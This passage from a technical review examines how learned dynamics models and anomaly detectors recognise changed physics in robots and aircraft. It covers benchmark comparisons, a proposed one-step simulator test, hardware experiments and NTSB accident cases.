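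The most informative comparison is between ensemble disagreement and the prediction error of a single forward model, because only prediction error uses the observed next state. The ensemble has exactly five times as many parameters as the single model, which suggests that it consists of five networks of the same design. Knowing the observed next state was far more useful than having four extra networks. On Acrobot, prediction error scored 0.868 and ensemble disagreement scored 0.587. On LunarLander, the scores were 0.686 and 0.536.

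The ranking was the same when the fault was gradual, with the scale rising over 200 steps. Disagreement scored 0.526 on LunarLander and 0.563 on Acrobot, and PEDM scored 0.729 and 0.894.

PEDM scored 0.927 for scaled dynamics on LunarLander in the first benchmark and 0.790 in the second. The second score is an average over weak and strong faults, and PEDM's scores at the five severities in the first benchmark's sweep average 0.791, so the lower score does not mean that PEDM performed worse.

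A CUSUM detector did even worse than the input-only scores, with 0.490 on LunarLander and 0.414 on Acrobot. Unlike the CUSUM described earlier, which adds up residuals, this one added up how far each state component was from its normal average, so the poor result is not evidence against a CUSUM of residuals.

### Why Breakout reverses the ranking

On Breakout, ensemble disagreement scored 0.843 for scaled dynamics and PEDM scored 0.727. The gradual fault showed a similar reversal, with disagreement at 0.772 and PEDM at 0.667. This result would contradict the proof if disagreement could detect changed dynamics at familiar states. Mittag and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but their description of the fault suggests a reason.

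The other two machines have positions and speeds as their state. In Breakout, each observation is four successive images, each a 10 × 10 grid of 0s and 1s. The benchmark turns these images into 128 numbers, each a fixed random weighted sum of the entries. Mittag and colleagues describe the live faults in Breakout as "observation-level feedback", which suggests that these faults scale changes in the 128 numbers instead of changing how the ball moves.

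Scaling the changes would produce observations that a healthy game cannot produce. When the ball enters a square, the corresponding entry normally changes from 0 to 1. If the fault multiplies the change by 1.6, the entry becomes 1.6. When the ball leaves, the entry changes from 1 to −0.6 instead of 0. The weighted sums are linear, so scaling the changes in the 128 numbers has the same effect as scaling the changes in the images. The first faulty observation would lie outside the training data, and the detectors would receive it as the current state one step later. Disagreement and distance would then rise because the inputs were new.

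By contrast, a lander that has moved 1.6 times as far as it should is usually still at an ordinary height and speed. The same fault can therefore leave the state familiar on LunarLander but make it impossible on Breakout. On this reading, the Breakout column is mostly a test of novel states, so the high score of ensemble disagreement is expected. Changing the ball's speed inside the game would test this explanation, because every image would still be possible.

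PEDM's low score needs a separate explanation, because the single forward model also compares its prediction with the outcome and scored 0.833. PEDM was weak on Breakout in general, scoring 0.805 there and at least 0.885 on every other machine when averaged over the four faults that all six machines share. This may be because PEDM measures error as the plain squared distance, while the forward model's score standardises the residual. Parts of the observation that are hard to predict even in a healthy game can therefore dominate PEDM's score.

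### Where ACTI's lead comes from

ACTI had the highest overall average, 0.958 compared with 0.917 for PEDM. This average covers only the four faults that passed the screening on all six machines: sensor noise, sensor dropout, the regime switch and the stuck actuator. Three of these rewrite the observations after the run, so the overall ranking shows little about changed dynamics.

ACTI's main idea, comparing forward and backward predictions, did not improve detection. A version with only the forward model had almost the same AUROC and raised an alarm about two steps earlier. Mittag and colleagues report this and recommend the simpler version.

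Most of the benefit came from averaging over time. At the middle severity, lengthening the window from one step to 20 raised the AUROC by 0.040 but delayed the alarm by four steps. This AUROC gain nearly equals ACTI's overall lead of 0.041 over PEDM, which scores each step separately, so PEDM with the same averaging might do about as well.

Averaging can also help with faults that are active only on some steps. A window of 20 steps usually contains several steps with the fault active, so it is less subject to the limit of ½ + q/2. For action-conditioned dynamics in Breakout, ACTI scored 0.894 and PEDM 0.600. Averaging was not enough on Acrobot, where no detector scored above 0.645 for this fault.

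Comparing each score with its usual value at the same time step added a further 0.009 and brought the alarm forward by 16 steps on average. This correction works for a simulated machine that starts every run in much the same way. A machine that runs continuously has no equivalent time step, so an engineer would have to correct for the state or the task instead.

Adding the action to the models raised the AUROC by only 0.010 in the full study, which used matched-time comparison and ten policies per machine. The gain had appeared to be 0.09 in an early pilot, which used one policy and compared steps within the same run. Mittag and colleagues changed both the comparison and the number of policies, so matched-time comparison may explain just part of the difference.

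The policies chose nearly the same action whenever they were in the same state, apart from 5% random actions on the machines with discrete controls and some noise on the others. The model could therefore infer the action almost entirely from the state. On scaled dynamics in LunarLander, ACTI scored 0.805 with the action and 0.803 without it. This small gain doesn't show that a detector can always ignore the action, which can be essential when a policy varies its actions more, as in the grid world of Eysenbach and colleagues.

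The follow-up also changed the alarm thresholds. Nearly all detectors now raised an alarm when a score exceeded 95% of healthy scores. PEDM's average delay fell to 12.5 steps, compared with 11.1 for ACTI. This supports the view that PEDM's long delays in the first benchmark came from its strict threshold, although its averages in the two benchmarks cover different faults. The new threshold is also very loose, since it triggers an alarm on 5% of healthy steps. Random alarms at that rate would come every 20 steps on average.

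### What the faults mix together

Neither study isolates one kind of mismatch. A matched-time comparison includes the later consequences of a fault, so PEDM's score can rise either because the dynamics have changed or because the model extrapolates badly to novel states.

The size of this problem depends on the fault. For scaled dynamics on LunarLander, kernel density scored only 0.602 in the follow-up, so the lander mostly stayed among familiar states. The higher scores of PEDM and ACTI therefore probably reflect the changed dynamics. The stuck actuator soon took the machine to unusual states, so a high score on that fault could reflect almost any mix of unusual states and changed dynamics.

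The regime switch tests more than novel states. It shifts every component of the recorded state by up to two standard deviations and increases the spread, but Mittag and colleagues do not run the simulator from the shifted states, so the recorded steps no longer obey the laws of motion. For example, if the switch adds a constant to the lander's velocity, its position should begin to change faster, but the recorded position still changes at a rate set by the old velocity. The recorded actions are also the ones the policy chose for the original states. These transitions would therefore differ from a dynamics model's predictions even if the model predicted perfectly at the new states.

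Kernel density's near-perfect 0.997 on the regime switch shows that a density score responds when the states move away from the training data. But the experiment can't show whether a residual would have stayed small, as it should when a model extrapolates correctly.

The noise, dropout and delay faults affect only the sensor readings, while the machine itself is healthy and in ordinary states. These faults matter in practice, but a high average score that includes them is weak evidence that a detector can recognise a change in friction or payload.

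### Resetting the simulator and taking one step

A simulator allows a much cleaner test. The experimenter takes a state and action from the healthy data, sets the simulator to that state, alters the physics, applies the action and records the next state. The experimenter then repeats the step from the same state with the original physics. Both steps start from the same state and use the same action, so any difference in a score must come from the next state.

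The same procedure can start from unfamiliar states, which gives four groups of steps.

| | Original physics | Altered physics |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar states** | Reference group | Changed dynamics only |
| **Unfamiliar states** | Novel states only | Both |

The AUROC of each group against the reference group measures how well a score detects that group's mismatch. For changed dynamics at familiar states, every input-only score must get exactly 0.5. A different value would indicate a bug, such as a detector with access to the next state.

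For the cart, suppose the test draws speeds evenly from 0 to 2 and raises friction from 0.5 to 0.6. With a perfect model, the signed residual scores about 0.74, and unfamiliar speeds contribute nothing to this score. The test could also show at which speeds the fault is visible. At speed 0 the extra friction has no effect and the residual scores 0.5, while at speed 2 it scores 0.92.

Danesh and Fern, Nasvytis and colleagues, and Mittag and colleagues don't report this test for changed dynamics, because they all score steps from runs that continue after the fault. Lu and colleagues' test with exploiting policies covers the half that concerns novel states, because they reset the simulator and took one step with unchanged physics. Altering a mass before that step would have covered changed dynamics too.

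Existing data could provide a rough version. In Mittag and colleagues' live faults, the faulty run and its paired healthy run use the same seed, so they are in the same state when the fault begins. Scoring only the first step after onset would compare two outcomes from identical inputs. The first benchmark has only 20 such pairs for each fault, all from the same moment in a run.

Detectors that use windows have no recent history just after a reset, so the tester has to supply the healthy steps that led up to the chosen state. At the first faulty step, a 20-step window would then contain 19 healthy steps, and the score would hardly change. This test would fairly measure how the detector responds to the first faulty step, but it would be a poor guide to how well the detector works after 20 faulty steps.

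Some simulators also store information that is missing from the recorded state, such as forces at a contact point. Setting only the recorded values would then change the next state even with the original physics. The pairs with unchanged physics would reveal this, because their outcomes would not match the original data as they should.

The one-step test cannot replace full runs because it does not measure how soon the detector raises an alarm, or whether the controller's reaction hides the fault or makes it more visible. Using both tests could show how much a detector's score gains from what happens after the first step. For example, if PEDM scored 0.70 on paired single steps and 0.79 over whole runs with the same fault, that gain would be 0.09.

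## Tests on physical machines and records of real failures

Only a simulator can repeat a step from exactly the same state with different physics. On a physical machine, the experimenter has to add a weight, cut the throttle or disable a joint and then let the machine keep running, which makes it hard to separate the change in dynamics from its consequences. Physical trials are also slow and can damage the robot, and several of the experiments below consist of a single run.

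### A car that loses its throttle

Iten and colleagues, whose error bound has a separate term for drift, compared learners that discard old data with one that keeps everything. They scored each learner by its regret, which is the reward that the best policy for the machine's current condition would have earned minus the reward the learner earned, summed over all episodes.

The first test used a simulated pendulum and a GP model. From episode 10 on, the maximum torque was half its original value. The learner that kept all its data continued to lose reward at a steady rate, while the two that discarded data recovered.

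They then replaced the GP with an ensemble of five neural networks and gradually weakened the actuators of several simulated robots. HalfCheetah's actuators, for instance, began decaying towards 20% of their original strength at episode 400. All three learners performed about equally well before the decay, but afterwards the one that kept all its data did much worse than the other two. Those two also periodically mixed new random weights into their networks, so discarding data may not explain the whole difference.

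The hardware test removed this complication, because the two learners differed only in whether they emptied their data buffer. A small radio-controlled car had to turn and park at a target. At full throttle, the best method was to slide into place. After episode 14, Iten and colleagues cut the maximum throttle to 25% over three episodes, which left ordinary parking as the only option. After 30 episodes, only the learner that had emptied its buffer could park the car. It also had a higher average reward over six random seeds.

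That learner emptied its buffer on a fixed schedule, every 15 episodes, and one reset happened to come almost exactly when the throttle began to fall. If the throttle had dropped after episode 22, eight episodes of full-throttle data would have stayed in the buffer until episode 30. The experiment is good evidence that stale data can stop a real car from learning a task it can still do, but it did not test whether a learner can detect that its data are stale. The learner used ensemble disagreement only to decide where to explore. Iten and colleagues leave data-dependent resets, like those of Brunzema and colleagues, to future work.

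### Measuring how long a prediction lasts

An older line of work, called event-triggered learning, does use measurements to decide when to relearn a model. *Event-triggered Learning for Resource-efficient Networked Control* (Solowjow, Baumann and colleagues, 2018) considers a receiver that must track the state of a distant machine without constant messages. The receiver predicts the state with a model. The machine runs the same prediction and sends its true state only when the prediction error reaches a limit δ. The prediction then restarts from that state.

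With an accurate model, only noise causes prediction errors, so messages are rare. For the cart at v = 1 and u = 0.5, with δ = 0.1, a perfect model of the healthy cart would need a correction about once in 2,000 steps. If friction rises to 0.6, each step adds at most 0.01 to the error, and the first correction comes after about 15 steps. The interval between messages is therefore an outcome-based signal, and it reflects the accumulation of small errors, much as a CUSUM does.

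The system learns a new model when

|average of the last N intervals − average of simulated intervals| ≥ κ, where κ = τ_max·√((2/N)·ln(4/η))

The simulated intervals come from the model, which is assumed to be correct. τ_max is the longest interval the system allows, and η is the accepted probability of a false alarm at one check. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded values is likely to be from its expected value. The formula is conservative when most intervals are far shorter than τ_max.

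Solowjow and colleagues tried this on a real cart that balances a pole. They averaged the intervals over 60 seconds, and the system relearned only after the condition had held for 120 seconds. At 240 seconds, they put weights on top of the pole, and the intervals became shorter. After the 120-second wait, the system moved the cart back and forth at varying frequencies and fitted a new model to the resulting data. Predicted and measured intervals then matched again.

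The signal clearly responded to the added weight, but the built-in wait hides how quickly. The formal guarantee does not quite apply, because the pole is not a linear system with Gaussian noise and the experiment used a κ slightly below the value from the theorem. In *Event-triggered Learning*, Solowjow and Trimpe (2019) later compared the whole distribution of intervals with the model's. This can reveal changes that don't affect the average, but they tested it only in simulation.

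### A performance score that detects an added weight

Schlüter, Solowjow and Trimpe (2019), in *Event-triggered Learning for Linear Quadratic Control*, monitored the quantity their controller was designed to minimise, a weighted sum of squared states and motor commands. They totalled it over the last 200 steps, or 0.4 seconds, and used the model to compute the range in which the total should lie. If the total stayed outside that range for more than ten seconds, it triggered an alarm.

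The researchers used a rotary pendulum, a pole balanced on the end of a motor-driven arm. They started with a slightly wrong model, and the alarm sounded after 17.8 seconds. Relearning cut the average cost roughly in half. After about six minutes they attached a magnetic weight to the pole, and the alarm sounded at 374 seconds, so the compulsory ten seconds probably made up most of the delay.

The cost of a single step depends only on the state and the command, so by the earlier proof the attached weight can't affect it on the first step. The weight does affect the sum over 200 steps, because the heavier pole swings differently and the controller reacts. A push on an unchanged pendulum also raises the cost, so Schlüter and colleagues added the ten-second wait to ignore such disturbances, including the jolt of attaching the weight. A lasting alarm therefore means performance no longer matches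 the model. The cause could be changed dynamics or a persistent move to states where the linear model is poor. If the controller can compensate for a change without raising the cost much, no alarm will sound.

Schlüter and colleagues had two practical problems that are easy to miss in simulation. As the arm turned, the sensor cable twisted and pushed on it, which changed the dynamics, so they considered only runs in which the cable stayed near its proper position. They could also easily detect a tilt of the base by one degree or more, but relearning was difficult because the linear model could not represent the tilted pendulum.

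### Planning around wrong predictions

A robot can also leave its model unchanged and avoid actions whose outcomes the model has predicted wrongly. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) introduces one such method, CMAX. After each action, CMAX compares the observed state with the predicted one. If they differ by more than a tolerance, it adds a large penalty to that action in that state and, in large state spaces, in nearby states too. The planner then looks for another route.

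The physical tests of CMAX used one arm of a PR2, a research robot. The model was engineered rather than learned, but the residual works the same way. In the first task, the model treated a heavy dumbbell as a light object. The planned path went over an obstacle, but the arm reached its torque limits and could not rise any further, so it carried the dumbbell behind the obstacle instead. In the second task, the shoulder lift joint was disabled, but the model still treated it as working.

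| Task | Correct model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an object past an obstacle | 26 steps, 22.8 s | 36 steps, 25.8 s |
| Reach a target with a seven-joint arm | 10 steps, 25.8 s | 13 steps, 32.4 s |

These are single runs. In a simulation of the arm with ten random starting positions and targets, CMAX reached the target every time. A planner that corrected the model itself, but did not generalise to nearby states, succeeded three times.

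CMAX's signal identifies where a residual occurs, which is more useful to a planner than a general alarm because the arm can keep using the model everywhere else. But the signal depends on which variables the model contains. In the dumbbell task, the model predicted only the hand's position, and the arm's controllers supplied whatever torque was necessary. The weight therefore produced no large residual until the controllers reached their torque limit. A model that took torque as an input could have shown a residual as soon as the arm lifted the dumbbell.

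CMAX's proof assumes that some path to the goal always avoids every action the model is known to predict wrongly. The follow-up paper, *CMAX++* (2020), acknowledges that this assumption can be hard to satisfy. In Vemula and colleagues' simulated grid world with unmodelled ice on 80% of the cells, CMAX needed 2,869 steps on average, while a method that learned without a model needed 996. A cart whose friction has fallen at every speed poses a similar problem, because the old model is wrong whenever the cart is moving.

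### Half a second of history

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained a walking robot to adapt continuously without ever signalling that conditions have changed. In simulation, its policy received eight numbers that summarised the payload, motor strength, ground friction and terrain height. A second network learned to estimate those numbers from the last 50 states and actions, or half a second of walking. On the real robot, only the estimate is available. The second network updates it ten times a second, while the policy chooses actions a hundred times a second.

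Neither network predicts the next state, so the system is not a dynamics model. Like a residual, it uses the difference between the movement the robot commands and the movement it makes, which depends on the robot's load and the ground.

Kumar and colleagues trained the 12 kg robot with simulated payloads of up to 6 kg. In hardware tests of up to five trials per condition, it carried as much as 12 kg with a high success rate. With the adaptation switched off, it rarely fell but could not walk forward with more than 8 kg. With its feet covered in plastic, the robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs.

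In one of the oil runs, the feet began to slip after about two seconds, and two of the eight numbers changed. The rhythm of the gait then returned roughly to normal and the knee torque settled at a slightly higher level, but the two numbers stayed at their new values. A speed controller has the same effect when it holds the cart at v = 1 after friction rises. A monitor that tracked only the gait's rhythm could have indicated that the problem was over, while the combined history of states and actions still showed that the ground was slippery.

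The eight numbers are not enough to identify the cause. Kumar and colleagues point out that different physical parameters can have identical effects on what the robot measures, as mass, friction and actuator gain do for the cart. In simulations where conditions changed at random during a run, their method succeeded in 73.5% of runs, close to the 76.2% for a policy that knew the true conditions. A version that estimated the physical parameters themselves succeeded in only 56.5%, and the policy without adaptation in 52.1%.

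The network raises no alarm, so it has no false-alarm rate or delay to compare with the other methods. It produces an estimate under any conditions, even those unlike its training data. This worked at 12 kg, but a user would have no warning if it failed at 14 kg.

### Comair flight 3272

Accident investigators have to reconstruct a change that nobody planned. On 9 January 1997, Comair flight 3272, an Embraer EMB-120 twin-propeller airliner, was flying to Detroit in icing conditions. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (1999), it was in a left turn at 4,000 feet when the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft rolled until it was nearly upside down and crashed near Monroe, Michigan, killing all 29 people on board.

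The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) that the crew lost control after a thin, rough layer of ice formed on the lifting surfaces. It said the probable cause was failures by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), including inadequate certification standards for icing and the lack of adequate minimum airspeeds. The crew's decision to fly near the bottom of the speed range with the flaps retracted was a contributing factor.

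Ice changes the dynamics of an aircraft, because the same speed, power and control positions produce less lift and more drag. The low speed also put the aircraft near the edge of its normal range of states. The FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT*, a summary of the accident, attributes the lost lift and added drag to the ice and low speed together, so this was a mixed case. The NTSB notes that certification flights had not typically included thin ice with a texture like sandpaper, so the iced aircraft would have been in a novel state for a model trained on those flights with ice roughness as an input.

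Like the cart's speed controller, an autopilot can hide such a change. It does this by moving the ailerons, the control surfaces that roll the aircraft. In the same report, the NTSB reviews earlier upsets that it calls "autopilot-masked" and warns that a reliable autopilot can make crews less vigilant.

A novelty score computed from height, speed and bank angle would probably have shown only the low airspeed, and it would have been the same for an aircraft without ice. Adding the aileron position to the inputs might have helped. The best candidate is the residual from a model of the clean aircraft that predicts acceleration and roll from power, speed and control positions. The residual would show extra drag because the aircraft would slow down more than the model predicted.

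There is some evidence that this residual was present before the crash. The NTSB's later performance and simulator studies estimated roughly when the drag began to rise and examined the effectiveness of the ailerons. Nobody had measured the ice, and NASA's *National Transportation Safety Board Aircraft Accident Investigation Supported* describes having to use an ice-growth program to work out what kinds of contamination the aircraft might have had. But the investigators knew that something had gone wrong and had months to look for it. An onboard monitor would have had to raise an alarm in time, without raising one in every patch of rough air. It would also have depended on its sensors, and the NTSB documents anomalies in the flight data recorder's readings.

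Ten weeks before the crash, the FAA told the NTSB that a working group would consider a rule to require ice detectors, "aerodynamic performance monitors" or some other warning of ice. An ice detector measures the hidden variable directly. A performance monitor compares the aircraft's performance with what it should be, so it is an outcome-based signal. For two other aircraft, the ATR-42 and ATR-72, the FAA reported a simpler measure that required pilots to turn off the autopilot in icing from unusually large droplets. Turning it off removes the feedback that can hide the change.

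### A roll too slow to notice

The NTSB's report also describes an incident in which the opposite signal would be correct. In December 1991, an Evergreen International Airlines Boeing 747 was carrying cargo at night at 31,000 feet on autopilot. The pilots saw a failure light for the navigation system, checked their other instruments and found the aircraft in a steep right bank with its nose down. It rolled past 90 degrees, lost about 10,000 feet and approached the speed of sound before the pilots regained control.

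The NTSB classed this as a "slow-over" roll, in which the autopilot banks the aircraft so gradually that the crew may not feel it. The NTSB's recommendations concerned autopilot failures that send wrong commands to the flight controls. If such a failure caused the roll, the aircraft responded normally to its control surfaces. A dynamics model that took the positions of those surfaces as inputs could have predicted the roll correctly, and its residual would then have stayed small even as the aircraft turned onto its side.

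A simple check on the bank angle, an input-only signal, would have detected the roll. The NTSB recommended such a warning for the 747. The FAA declined to require it on existing aircraft, noting that new 747s already had a bank-angle alert and that these roll incidents occurred less than once per 100,000 flight hours.

### How common each kind is

Two cases are too few to show which mismatch is more frequent, and investigators write long reports only about serious events. The broadest survey, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), covers a very different kind of data. It examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets, using over 86,000 model configurations. Changes in the rule relating inputs to output were the most common kind of shift, although existing benchmarks had implicitly concentrated on covariate shift.

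*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes this to missing variables and hidden confounders (unrecorded factors that affect both the inputs and the output). For example, a person's age and occupation leave much of their income unexplained, and the unexplained part differs between places. The paper's tests cover 7,650 natural shifts from one place to another, in data on income, mobility and public insurance coverage. The paper notes that covariate shift is more common in image recognition, because people label the same picture consistently wherever it comes from.

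A robot resembles both. A well-instrumented robot should have fewer hidden variables than a table of incomes, but payload, wear and ground friction are the kind of missing variable that the 2024 paper identifies as the problem. A robot also chooses its own actions, so each new policy can take it to states that its old data do not cover, whereas an income model's predictions do not affect who is surveyed.

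The answer for robots would also depend on how events are counted. A warehouse arm that lifts a different box every ten seconds changes its payload thousands of times a day but might get a new policy only once a month. If the arm weighs each box and passes the weight to the model, most of those payload changes no longer count as changes in dynamics. A rate like the FAA's, in events per operating hour, would be more informative than a share of datasets. Researchers could then use the earlier test at a familiar state to sort the events by kind.
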